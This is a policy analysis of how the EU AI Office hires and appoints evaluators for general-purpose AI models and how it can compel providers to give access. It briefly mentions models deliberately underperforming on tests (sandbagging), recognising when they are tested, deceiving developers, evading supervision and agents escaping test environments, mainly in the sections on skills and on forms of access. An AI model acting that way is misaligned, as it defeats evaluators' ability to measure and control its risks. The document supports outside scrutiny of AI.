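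The AI Office chose Technopolis Group's consortium for sociotechnical risks such as discrimination (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026). Technopolis, a consultancy, had helped the office prepare the first Code of Practice. Its partners include TNO, a large Dutch public research organisation, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit that examines algorithms for bias. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

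The procurement adviser had warned that such tenders usually go to "the same standard consultants", who know the paperwork but have little expertise in AI. The adviser's company sells help with bids, so it has an interest in saying this. Of the three lots whose main contractors are known, specialists won the one on biological and related risks, and consultancies with technical partners won the other two. The adviser also thought that organisations with fewer than 15 people would need a partner to bid at all, which would make it hard for most small European evaluators to lead a lot.

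Capgemini announced its selection on 5 November 2026, 18 months after the tender opened and more than three months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' attacks. The contractors for cyber offence have therefore had little time to build anything the AI Office could use this winter to investigate the cases now before it.

### What the money buys

If all six contracts run for three years, as the contracts for biological and sociotechnical risks roughly do, the average annual ceiling is:

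€9.08 million ÷ 6 lots ÷ 3 years ≈ €0.50 million per lot per year

The actual figure ranges from €0.36 million for the agentic interface to €0.67 million for cyber offence. If a technical specialist costs €150,000 a year including overheads, the average lot would pay for between three and four people, with nothing left for computing or outside experts. Capgemini has more than 410,000 employees, but on the same assumptions its lot would pay for four or five people across all three partners.

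Six organisations share the €0.6 million a year for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An uplift study with a hundred biologists, each paid €500 a day for two days, would cost €100,000 in fees alone. The consortium can therefore afford some large studies, but probably not one for every important new model. Reusing existing tests is much cheaper, which helps explain why the tender calls for it.

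The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's evaluator, had an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. That budget is about 25 times the tender's annual ceiling of €3 million, though this comparison leaves out the AI Office's own staff. Adding 40 people at €150,000 each brings the European total to about €9 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure.

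The institute's individual contracts can also be large. Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's procurement site, lists one for research and development consultancy worth up to £5.3 million, which ran from October 2024 to March 2025. That is up to about £1 million a month, compared with a ceiling of about €250,000 a month for all six lots of the European tender.

This spending has given the institute a longer testing record than any local evaluator has. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models, some of them before release under agreements with their developers. It also gives away Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, which European testers can use without permission. The Commission itself relies on the institute's findings, citing them in its cybersecurity action plan to show how quickly models are learning to complete long hacking tasks without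 help.

METR, with roughly 30 staff in 2025, is much closer in size to the AI Office's safety unit. METR's largest announced grant was $17 million from philanthropists in 2024. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on software tasks and calculated how long a task could be before a model failed half the time. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Other researchers and policymakers now use the measure widely, although most of the testing required only black-box access.

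METR's example suggests that the AI Office can do useful evaluations without hundreds of people, but it needs a team that spends most of its time on them and keeps the same tools and people from one model to the next. Six contractors on three-year contracts, managed by officials who also supervise companies, may find this harder than a single organisation would.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. The British institute has priority access to national machines such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 advanced chips. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 of the same type. The EU would only have to reserve part of such a machine for evaluators. They would need it mainly for open-weight models and simulated environments, since a closed model normally runs on its provider's computers.

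### Skills in Europe and skills from abroad

Europe is strongest in cybersecurity, audits for bias and other effects on fundamental rights, risk modelling, and attacks on safeguards. The AI Office could probably get a competent black-box test in any of these areas from organisations in the EU, and may eventually get something better in cybersecurity. The European Commission believes that Europe's security specialists give it the potential to lead in cyber evaluations, though this is a judgement about potential rather than past performance.

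The AI Office buys its biological evaluations mainly from American organisations, and for harmful manipulation it also uses FAR.AI's red-teaming. Loss of control is the least certain area and the most relevant to agents that escape from test environments. Much of the best-known work on whether models deceive their developers or evade supervision comes from Apollo Research in London and METR in California.

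The same applies to embedded evaluation. In its November call for experts, the European Commission gave Apollo Research's principles and a white paper from GovAI, another British organisation, as examples of work on the subject. It also cited a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The Commission particularly wants to hear from people who have done such evaluations or will soon do so, and probably few EU-based organisations have had the chance.

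The Commission intends to establish an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity and may also cover biotechnology and other areas. Under the action plan, the capacity will offer providers "a European choice" for external evaluations, help them comply with the Code, and warn of new risks. It will therefore mostly do the work of an external evaluator, and the Commission would have to appoint it separately before it could act under Article 92. If providers hire it regularly, it would gain the experience that local evaluators now lack.

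### Whether location matters

The European Commission's main argument for local evaluators is that they would make the EU less dependent on foreign organisations. The EU already relies on foreign companies for the models, and if it also relies on foreign organisations to evaluate them, it may be unable to check either the models or the evaluations. In the action plan, the Commission treats it as urgent for the EU to have "some of this evaluation expertise", and the related infrastructure, on its own territory. As "some" implies, the Commission is not proposing to do without foreign evaluators.

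A foreign evaluator also answers to its own government. In February 2025 the chairman of the US House Judiciary Committee, Jim Jordan, subpoenaed large technology companies for their communications with foreign governments about restrictions on speech, including under EU law. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four people who lead European and British organisations campaigning against online hate and disinformation. There is no sign that American officials have objected to FAR.AI's or SecureBio's work for the AI Office. But if that work led to a large fine for an American company, a congressional committee could subpoena the two organisations' records. An organisation in Paris would be harder to subpoena, though its staff could still lose their US visas.

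The need for secrecy strengthens this argument. A contractor that writes private tests for the Commission knows what the Commission will look for, and in biology the tests may contain dangerous information. The Commission can contractually require any contractor to keep this information confidential, wherever it is based, but it can enforce the contract more easily against an organisation in the EU.

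The opposing argument is that good evaluators are too scarce for the Commission to reject them for being based outside Europe. An unskilled tester is likely to miss dangerous abilities, and a company can then cite the result as evidence that its model is safe. If the AI Office had restricted the biological lot to European organisations, it might have waited years for a test as good as SecureBio's while companies continued to release new models. Being based in Europe also does not guarantee independence from American companies, since many European consultancies do business with them.

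The case for a local evaluator is much stronger for holding private tests, and for handling a company's weights and internal records during an Article 92 evaluation, than for writing published tests. It hardly matters where a published test was written, because anyone can examine it and run it again. The AI Office can reasonably buy tests from American specialists and have its own staff or a local evaluator run them.

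The tender makes this possible because it gives the Commission private tools, written procedures and software to run them on. But tests need constant revision as models improve, and someone who only knows how to run a test may not notice when it has stopped working. Before the first contracts end, around the start of 2029, the AI Office should make sure Europeans can also repair and replace these tests.

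## Checking independence, competence and security

A European team that can run and repair a good test must also show that it is independent, competent and able to keep secrets. The EU has one set of requirements for experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 and another for external evaluators whom providers hire, so an organisation can meet one and fail the other.

### Requirements for appointed experts

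Appointed experts must meet the criteria that Article 68(2) of the AI Act sets for members of the Scientific Panel. They need expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or GPAI models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

Article 3 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lists what the Commission must consider when it judges an expert's independence:

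- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources
- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission

The Commission only has to "take into account" these ties, so none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. For example, it could accept an evaluator that earned 2% of its income from a provider and reject one that earned 60%. The twelve-month period is a minimum, so the Commission may consider an older contract if it thinks the contract still matters.

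A strict reading of "any provider" would exclude many candidates, because a company that sells an AI system under its own name is a provider of AI systems. This could include a consultancy with its own AI assistant, or a start-up whose AI tool tests other companies' models. The Commission will probably not read the criterion so literally, but a company contesting an appointment could argue for the strict reading.

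Each expert must also declare any interest that could compromise their independence, or that others could reasonably think compromises it, including relevant interests of close family members. The March 2026 draft had no such requirement, as Uuk (2026) pointed out for the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. The Commission took the requirement from its rules for the Scientific Panel. Those rules also oblige it to publish panel members' declarations, but the new regulation does not require this for other appointed experts, so outsiders may be unable to check theirs.

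The regulation has much less detail on competence. Uuk had asked for criteria such as experience of evaluating GPAI models, familiarity with adversarial testing and a record of independent technical work. The Commission left such criteria to its calls for experts to apply. A carelessly written call could therefore admit people who know a lot about AI but have never tested an agent.

Appointed experts come under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids EU officials to disclose business secrets, even after they leave their posts. Article 78(2) of the AI Act also requires them to have adequate cybersecurity and to delete data that is no longer needed. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, had asked for strict deletion requirements in its response to the draft.

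Before it appoints an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert "has in place or has access to" information security protocols. CCIA Europe had wanted the protocols to be strictly mandatory. The regulation does not set a technical standard, perhaps because the right level of security depends on the test. In the hospital test, an expert who only sends instructions to the model through a programming interface needs far less security than one who holds a copy of the weights. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a company cannot recall a stolen copy.

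The provider may submit "reasoned observations" if it believes an expert does not meet the criteria. This right was apparently a concession to industry, since CCIA Europe had complained that the draft gave companies no formal way to object. It argued that companies may know things about an expert that the Commission does not, such as ties to a competitor or past lawsuits.

The provider cannot veto an expert, however. The Commission may, but need not, dismiss an expert if the provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. (The dismissal clause refers to the wrong paragraph of the article, apparently by mistake.) The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances have changed enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or who fails to protect confidential information.

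The right to object will probably reveal only some conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to object to an expert who has worked for a rival, but little reason to object to one who has worked for the company itself and hopes to do so again. The Commission has to find conflicts involving the company itself through the declaration and its own checks.

### Three ways to select an expert

The Commission can select appointed experts in three ways. Under the standard procedure, it publishes a call for expressions of interest with its selection criteria. It can use the responses to set up a standing list, then choose experts from it later without another selection procedure. This would suit a small evaluator, which could do most of the paperwork once. Its independence would still need checking each time, because the 12 months are counted back from each new evaluation.

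The Commission can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. This is the fastest option because the panel has been in place since June, and it would be useful if the Commission decided this winter to evaluate a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The call for panel members (European Commission, 2025) promised a reserve list of qualified applicants who did not get a seat, but this option does not cover them. Members serve in a personal capacity, so appointing one does not appoint their employer.

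The rule on current ties is stricter for panel members, who may not work for a provider during their two-year term or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also follow the Commission's rules on classified information, which could matter in a biological or cyber evaluation.

CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments from the panel. It argued that the AI Act does not assign evaluations to the panel, and that experts who warn the AI Office about a model may not be impartial when they test it. The legal argument is weak because Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. The concern about impartiality is more serious. If a member had drafted an alert about a model's hacking ability and then ran the hospital test on it, a result that contradicted the alert would embarrass the member.

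The panel's rules cover only part of this problem. When the Commission appoints a member to an evaluation, it must check whether the appointment could affect the member's current work for the panel and, if so, give that work to someone else. The rules do not require it to check whether the panel work could affect the evaluation. The general duty of objectivity still applies, and the Commission can easily avoid the problem by choosing a member who did not work on the alert.

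The third way is public procurement under the EU's financial rules. CCIA Europe wanted this to be the only way, and wanted experts to be independent of the Commission itself. Open competition might make the choice look fairer, but the AI Office's first tender took about 18 months to produce a cyber contractor, long enough for a provider to release several new models.

The regulation does not require appointed experts to be EU citizens or based in the EU, and the panel's nationality quota does not apply to them. A local evaluator therefore has no formal advantage over a British or American one unless the Commission includes a local preference in a call.

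### Requirements for evaluators that providers hire

Under the Code of Practice, providers must normally have external evaluators test their frontier models, and the Code sets three conditions for an adequately qualified evaluator. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, the evaluator must:

- have significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models
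- have appropriate information security protocols in place
- have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any

The Code also gives examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation team members, such as a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, three years' work in a directly relevant field, or having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used. A former hospital security engineer without a degree could therefore qualify for the hospital test.

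The three conditions cover competence and security but not independence, and they do not show how the AI Office will judge borderline cases. The Office has begun to fill these gaps with a scoring system, which it proposed at an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. It published a report on the discussion on 21 October.

Under the proposal, the Office would score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission says in its summary that evaluators should have subject expertise and the skills to assess systemic risks, and should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. A provider could have managerial influence through a seat on the evaluator's board, financial influence by supplying most of the evaluator's income, and operational influence by choosing which tests the evaluator runs.

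The participants received the proposal well but had questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. These criteria are difficult to score because a provider usually pays its external evaluator, so the Office has to decide how much money, and on what terms, makes an evaluator dependent. The Office replied at the workshop and in the report, but described its answers as its current views, which may change as the field develops.

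The European Commission's invitation to the workshop expressly excluded the requirements for the Scientific Panel and for the experts the Commission appoints to conduct evaluations. An evaluator's score therefore neither entitles it to an appointment under Article 92 nor formally rules one out. In practice, the scoring and the assessment for appointment will probably influence each other, since the AI Office is involved in both.

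A score is also less useful to an evaluator than formal approval would be. With accreditation, a provider would know in advance that the evaluator was acceptable, whereas with a score it may still have to guess whether the Office will accept the evaluator for a particular risk. The Berlin think tank interface called for a clear accreditation scheme while experts were drafting the Code.

If the Office sets the standard too high, fewer evaluators will qualify, which could lead to fewer external tests. The Code allows a provider to go ahead without an external evaluator if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint a qualified one. The provider then only has to account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

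### A twelve-person evaluator

Suppose a company in Tallinn has twelve staff who specialise in testing whether AI agents can break into computer networks. Eight months ago it finished a paid evaluation for an American provider. It has ordinary office security but no secure facility for storing model weights.

The Commission is considering the company as an appointed expert for the hospital test. The contract falls within the 12 months, so the Commission must take it into account. If each employee costs €150,000 a year, the company needs €1.8 million annually, and a €300,000 contract would have covered a sixth of that. The Commission would presumably ask whether the company expects more work from the same client.

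It matters more whose model the Commission wants to test. If it belongs to a different provider, the old contract is a moderate concern. That provider might object that the testers have worked for a competitor and could leak the provider's secrets, but one finished contract would hardly prove "manifestly and unequivocally" that they are not independent. If the company tested this same model eight months ago, the Commission should choose someone else. The company would in effect be checking its own work, and if it found a serious danger now, it might have to admit missing it the first time.

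Waiting another four months would take the contract outside the minimum period but would not solve this last problem.

The company could still be appointed without a secure facility. The regulation accepts protocols that an expert "has access to", so the company could work in a government laboratory or on the provider's computers. It could also run the hospital test through a programming interface without holding the weights. But if the Commission wanted testers to retrain the model on European machines, the company would need a partner with a secure data centre.

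The same company might also want to be an external evaluator for a provider. A paid contract is normal in that role and shows experience. The AI Office would still assess the company's financial independence. A second contract with the same client could therefore lower its score, while one with a new client might raise it by making the company less dependent on either client.

The security condition is stricter here in one respect, because the Code requires an evaluator to have appropriate protocols "in place" and does not mention access to someone else's protocols. What counts as appropriate is a matter of judgement, though, and ordinary protocols may be enough if the model's weights stay on the provider's computers.

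The company would probably not be allowed to hold a copy of an unreleased model. The Code requires providers to encrypt the weights of such models, keep a register of every place they are stored, restrict physical access, and run background checks on contractors who might obtain access. A provider would have to extend these protections to Tallinn. Hiring two full-time security specialists would increase the company's staff by a sixth. The company is therefore probably good enough to test frontier models for either the Commission or a provider, as long as someone else stores and protects the weights.

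### Experience and independence

The Tallinn company's old contract counts against its independence but is also the best evidence of its competence. Evaluators usually get deeper access through an agreement with the provider, so the most experienced tend to have the most ties to the companies they test. If the Commission rejected everyone with a recent contract, it would lose much of an already small pool and might have to appoint people who had never worked with a frontier model.

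Checking only contracts would also miss some important ties. Uuk lists research funding, computing access, advisory board seats and institutional dependence as forms of involvement that the draft did not clearly cover. The final regulation has the same gaps, although its term "resources" might include computing access. An evaluator that receives no money but depends on a company's goodwill for early access to its models also has a reason not to criticise the company too harshly.

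Other EU rules deal with past ties in different ways. The audits required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, have a fixed waiting period. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) cites these audits as a precedent for outside scrutiny of AI. Uuk compares the AI rules with those of the European Medicines Agency.

| Who the rule covers | Which ties | Effect |
|---|---|---|
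| Appointed experts under the AI Act | Contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months | The Commission weighs them |
| Scientific Panel members | Employment or contracts with a provider during their term | Forbidden if they could affect independence |
| European Medicines Agency experts | Employment or advisory work in the industry in the previous three years | Restricted |
| Digital Services Act auditors | Non-audit services to the same company on the same matters in the previous 12 months | Forbidden |

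Uuk proposed phasing in the medicines agency's rules for AI. Until 2 August 2028, past ties would not restrict experts, who could come straight from a provider if they had no current ties. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude them. For the two years before those 12 months, the Commission would consider only ties to the provider under evaluation. This would be more lenient than the current rule at first and stricter later. It would bring in experienced people when the EU most needs them, but the first evaluations, which will probably set precedents, would be the easiest to attack as biased.

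Uuk also proposed that experts should not take jobs with providers, or form other ties to them, for 12 months after an appointment. This would stop an expert from writing a mild report in the hope of a job. The Commission did not adopt the proposal. An individual could probably accept such a ban, but it would be expensive for a small company. If all twelve people in Tallinn worked on an evaluation for three months, their time would cost €450,000. If providers normally supplied half of the company's €1.8 million income, a year without them would cost it €900,000. Few evaluators would accept an appointment on those terms unless the Commission paid much more or guaranteed them further work.

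Pooled funding would let an evaluator criticise one company without losing its main source of income. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic money is too unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers, would convene the first members and provide the initial money. The evaluator would still depend on the industry as a whole, however, and companies could stop paying if they disliked the results. A compulsory levy managed by a public body would be safer but would need new legislation.

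Rotation would limit how long an evaluator works with the same company. Under the Digital Services Act, an auditor may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. CCIA Europe wants to separate evaluators further, warning that one expert who tests several competing providers could leak trade secrets, and that uniform advice could leave those providers with the same weaknesses. But giving each company its own evaluator would require several qualified teams for every risk. It would also make models harder to compare, since differences in their results might come from the testers.

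Under the regulation, earlier appointments count in the assessment of an expert's independence, which discourages the Commission from using the same experts repeatedly. This is odd, since working for the Commission does not make an expert dependent on a provider. If the Commission gave this factor much weight, it would penalise the few people with experience of Article 92 evaluations.

For now, the Commission would do better to judge evaluators by the work they did for a provider than to reject anyone with a recent contract. It could treat paid testing more leniently than advice on how to design or defend a model, as the Digital Services Act does with audits. It could also exclude evaluators from assessing any model they had already tested for the provider, and publish all experts' declarations. These measures would cost little and leave most of the pool available.

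The EU evaluation capacity planned for 2027 will face the same problem, because the Commission might want it to test models from providers that recently hired it.

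## Ordering a provider to open its model

Appointment alone does not give an evaluator more access than the public has. If the provider will not open its model voluntarily, the Commission can order it to do so with an access decision under Article 92(3) of the AI Act. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had announced no such decision. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish access decisions, so it could have sent one to another company without disclosing it.

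### From questions to an access decision

The process normally starts with a request for information under Article 91. The AI Office titled its August requests "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports. In EU competition law, a company can be penalized for answering a simple request falsely, but not for leaving it unanswered. Under Article 91, however, a provider risks a fine for failing to respond as well as for incomplete or misleading answers, Christoph notes.

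Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted to make this dialogue compulsory because the provider's existing documents might make access unnecessary. The Commission kept it optional, which prevents a provider from using it to delay an evaluation. The AI Office will often want a dialogue anyway, because it is hard to write a precise access decision without knowing how the provider runs its model.

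The AI Office must also consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, but it does not need the Board's approval. The Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March, according to Uuk. If the AI Office waited for that meeting, it could not start an evaluation this winter. But Article 92 does not require the consultation to take place at a meeting, so the AI Office could presumably write to the members instead.

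The Commission then needs one of the two legal grounds for an evaluation, which are checking compliance and investigating systemic risks. If it wants to check compliance, a company that has answered every question may argue that the AI Office already has enough information. The Commission could reply that a company's description of its own tests does not show whether the tests were any good. It can avoid this argument by investigating systemic risks instead, but only for a frontier model.

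Under Article 92(4), the request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the decision must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. It may also set minimum requirements for the model's performance, latency (how long it takes to reply) and throughput (how much work it can do in a given time).

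These minimums matter because a slow connection can make a test impractical. Suppose that each of the hundred attempts in the hospital test takes 500 steps, and the model needs ten seconds for each step. If the attempts run one after another, the test takes:

100 × 500 × 10 seconds = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days

If each step takes a minute, the test takes 35 days. Running 20 attempts at once would cut this to less than two days, so the Commission should specify how many simultaneous attempts the provider must allow.

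A provider can request more time before the deadline expires. It can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends it. According to PPC Land (2026), AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that the draft regulation gave providers no way to contest the terms of access before complying. The final regulation does not add one, so a provider that wants to keep its model closed during litigation has to obtain a suspension quickly.

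### What the Commission can ask for

The Act mentions access through programming interfaces (APIs) "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation lists several more forms of access but does not define them. The table shows how evaluators could use each one in the hospital test.

| Form of access | What it could show | What has to leave the provider's computers |
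|---|---|---|
| API | Whether the model can break into the network with its usual safeguards on | The model's replies |
| Internal access | Whether an unreleased version, or one with fewer safeguards, does better | The model's replies |
| Source code | Which filters surround the model, and whether the software treats evaluators differently from customers | Nothing, if evaluators read it on site |
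| Weights | Whether further training removes refusals or brings out hidden skills | Nothing, unless evaluators need their own copy |
| Hosting infrastructure | Whether the provider's monitoring would notice the attack, and whether an agent could escape | Possibly some logs |
| Inspecting and changing the system state | Whether the model recognises the test, and what it does if evaluators suppress that recognition | Measurements of the model's internal values |
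| Everything employees can use | Whether the company's own tools get more out of the model than the evaluators' tools do | Nothing, if evaluators work on the company's systems |

Uuk supports the long list because tests through an API can miss serious risks. He cites METR's warning, in its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, that its method could not reliably detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. If a model failed all hundred hospital attempts on purpose, an evaluator with only API access might wrongly conclude that the model could not hack.

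Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test versions of a model from before the company added safeguards, but the Commission did not include one. The Commission can still demand access to all elements of the model that the evaluation needs, which probably covers such a version if the company has kept it. Otherwise, the company could argue that a duty to give access to a model does not oblige it to build a new one. Evaluators with access to the weights could try to remove the safeguards themselves.

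BSA asked the Commission to drop source code from the list, arguing that it adds little to an evaluation and could reach competitors. The request was unlikely to succeed because the Act expressly names source code, and an implementing regulation can't remove a power that the Act grants.

BSA has a better case on the weights. It points out that regulators otherwise require companies to guard the weights closely, and cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that lists 38 ways of attacking them. It also warns that if the EU can demand weights, governments with weaker security or hostile aims may do the same. It suggests instead that outsiders run tests in secure environments where the developer keeps custody of the weights.

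The regulation allows evaluators to work on the provider's machines, because it refers to "access to model weights" and does not require the provider to hand over a copy. An evaluator could retrain the model there and learn nearly everything that a copy would show. A copy would mainly make it easier to hide the tests from the provider and to continue them if cooperation broke down. The Commission should therefore rarely need a copy, and most local evaluators could do without a data centre secure enough to hold a frontier model's weights.

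BSA also opposed letting evaluators change the system state. It argued that the Commission has the power to evaluate models but not to intervene in them, and that the Commission might alter a model that customers are using. The provider can keep the customers' model unchanged by running a separate copy for the evaluators. If evaluators could not make changes, they might see a sign that the model recognised the test, but they could not check whether this affected its behaviour.

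Access to the hosting infrastructure is harder to arrange when a model runs on another company's cloud. BSA noted that the provider may have no right to give the Commission access, and proposed a separate procedure for the cloud company. The regulation contains no such procedure, and Article 92 makes the provider responsible for giving access. This is less of a problem for open-weight models, which evaluators can run on their own machines.

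Even the broadest form of access covers the model, not the company's staff or records. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that a model's safety also depends on the company's decisions about what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She says companies do not have to disclose these choices as decisions. An evaluator may find signs of them in internal tools, but the AI Office will mostly have to ask about them under Article 91.

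### Restrictions and logs

A provider may not place technical or other constraints on access that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". In the hospital test, it could break this rule by suspending the evaluators' account as soon as they asked the model to attack a network. A filter that blocks such requests would also be an obstacle if the Commission wanted to know how skilled the model is, but it would have to stay on for a test of how well the safeguards work. The access decision should therefore state which safeguards the provider must switch off, and for which tests.

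The Commission may also require the provider to disable logs that could track its access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk welcomed this because a company that could see the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. It could also learn what the Commission's private tests contain.

CCIA Europe objected that providers need logs to protect their models, and that Article 55 requires frontier providers to have adequate cybersecurity. Turning the logs off could also breach rules that other authorities enforce, such as data protection law. BSA added that a provider without logs could not check whether the evaluators had used their access only for the stated purpose. Both associations preferred technical safeguards or a logging protocol agreed with the Commission.

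The provider could serve both aims by recording who connected, when, and how much data left its systems, but not the prompts or the replies. It could then detect an attempt to copy the weights without seeing the hospital test. The Commission can disable logs only as far as necessary, so it would probably have to accept this arrangement where it works. Verifying that the provider has stopped recording the prompts is harder, because an evaluator using an API can't see what happens on the server. For a very sensitive private test, the Commission may also need access to the infrastructure, or its own copy of the model.

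### If the provider refuses

A complete refusal is fairly easy to prove. Under Article 101(1), the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access for an evaluation. The Commission needs a valid access decision, proof that the provider received it, and evidence that the deadline passed without access. It does not have to show that the model is dangerous or that the provider neglected any other duty, so it can prove the infringement without testing the model.

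Waiting is unlikely to help the company because the Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is ongoing, that period starts only when the conduct ends.

However, a fine does not give the Commission access to the model. EU law often deals with this problem through periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies. The implementing regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits, but Uuk pointed out that neither the draft nor Article 101 set out when and how the Commission could impose them on GPAI providers, or the maximum amount. The final text doesn't either. The Commission could adopt a second access decision and fine the company again if it still refused, but this would mean repeating most of the procedure, including giving the company a chance to reply. A rich company might prefer to pay the fines rather than reveal its secrets.

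Refusal also leaves the Commission without the evidence it wanted. In anti-dumping cases, EU law lets the Commission decide on the facts available when a company does not cooperate. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for models, so the Commission cannot assume that a closed model would have passed the hospital test's last barrier. It can still evaluate the version that the public can use under Article 92, because that article lets it request access but does not require access for every evaluation. If the evaluation showed that this version was dangerous enough, the Commission could demand mitigation.

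In an emergency, the Commission might treat the refusal as the prima facie infringement it needs to order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market. It would still need other evidence of a risk of serious damage. CCIA Europe argues that this power is unlawful because the Act provides interim measures only for AI systems, and an implementing regulation cannot extend them to models. The Commission kept the power, but a company that lost access to the EU market this way would almost certainly raise the objection in court.

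Partial compliance will probably be more common than refusal, and it is harder to prove. A provider might:

- open the model on the last day, but with too little capacity for the planned tests
- supply an older or weaker version
- leave a filter on and call it part of the model
- take a week to answer each technical question

Each of these could have an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of chips, so the access decision needs precise wording. If it required the provider to allow 20 attempts at once with replies within ten seconds, evaluators could use their records to show that the provider allowed only two. With a requirement for "adequate" access, lawyers could argue for months about what was adequate. A substituted model is harder to detect. Evaluators can compare its answers with those of the public version, but the answers may differ only because the provider removed the safeguards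 as ordered.

The AI Office needs technical staff as well as lawyers to write these decisions. According to Mätzler, it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. The expert appointed to run the tests should also help before the decision is issued, since that person knows best what would prevent the tests from being run.

### From draft to final text

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April and adopted the regulation on 20 July. The adopted text keeps almost all the powers that industry opposed, but ties them more closely to the purpose of the evaluation. The table compares the final version with the draft as described by PPC Land, BSA and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

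| Subject | Draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the evaluation's purpose | No necessity test, in BSA's reading | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Employee-level access | On the list | Still on the list, with an added note that access is "not limited to" it |
| Timing | Access in a "timely and effective manner" | Access "without undue delay" and by the deadline in the decision |
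| Logs | Provider may have to disable and remove them | Provider may have to disable them |
| Real-time data through APIs | Commission chooses the method | Commission chooses, but may first invite the provider to suggest others |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The rule on employee-level access is now clearer and broader. AI & Partners had criticised it as inconsistent, because evaluators' access would depend on how much each provider gives its own staff. A company that gives only five engineers access to the weights might have claimed that evaluators were entitled to very little. Under the final wording, the Commission can ask for more access than employees have.

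The minimum technical requirements and the ban on impeding constraints also seem to be new, since none of these accounts of the draft mentions them. If so, the Commission became stricter about obstruction while making concessions on procedure.

Both sides failed to get several things they asked for. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, and BSA had asked for an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer. Uuk had asked for longer evaluations of frontier models and public summaries of the results. The regulation sets no minimum length for an evaluation, so the Commission has to secure enough time in each access decision.

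### No right to enter a provider's offices

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can inspect the premises of very large online platforms, copy records and demand explanations of their algorithms. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation gives it such a power over GPAI providers, so if a provider does not open its model, officials cannot enter its premises and open it themselves.

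The AI Office does have this power over the AI systems it now supervises under Article 75. It has all the powers of a market surveillance authority for these systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes powers of remote and on-site inspection. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the same amendments introduced periodic penalty payments. The Commission therefore has stronger tools for investigating a company's chatbot than for investigating the model behind it, even when both run on the same servers.

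EU courts have held in competition cases that the Commission may not use what it finds in an inspection for a purpose other than the stated one, although it may open a new inquiry into something it comes across. A company would rely on these rulings if the AI Office inspected its chatbot to learn about the model instead of issuing an access decision.

Inspection powers would also be less useful against a foreign company than against a European one. EU officials cannot enter an office in California without American consent, and an inspection in Dublin might find only legal and sales staff, with no model weights on site. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier companies. The Commission could arrange this with a willing company, but Article 92 lets it order access only for a particular evaluation.

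### Proportionality and foreign law

Industry wanted the Commission to ask for no more access than it needs. CCIA Europe argued that the Commission should prefer APIs and use deeper access only as a last resort. The regulation only requires access to be "appropriate", but EU law generally requires public authorities to choose the least burdensome measure that will achieve their aim. Article 78(2) of the Act also limits requests for data to what is strictly necessary.

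The Commission does not have to try every weaker form of access first. If it wants to know whether a model recognises tests, it can explain why the model's replies alone will not show this and ask for the system state immediately. But it should not ask for a copy of the weights just because the regulation mentions them. If a court annulled the access decision as excessive, a fine for refusing to comply with it would probably be annulled too.

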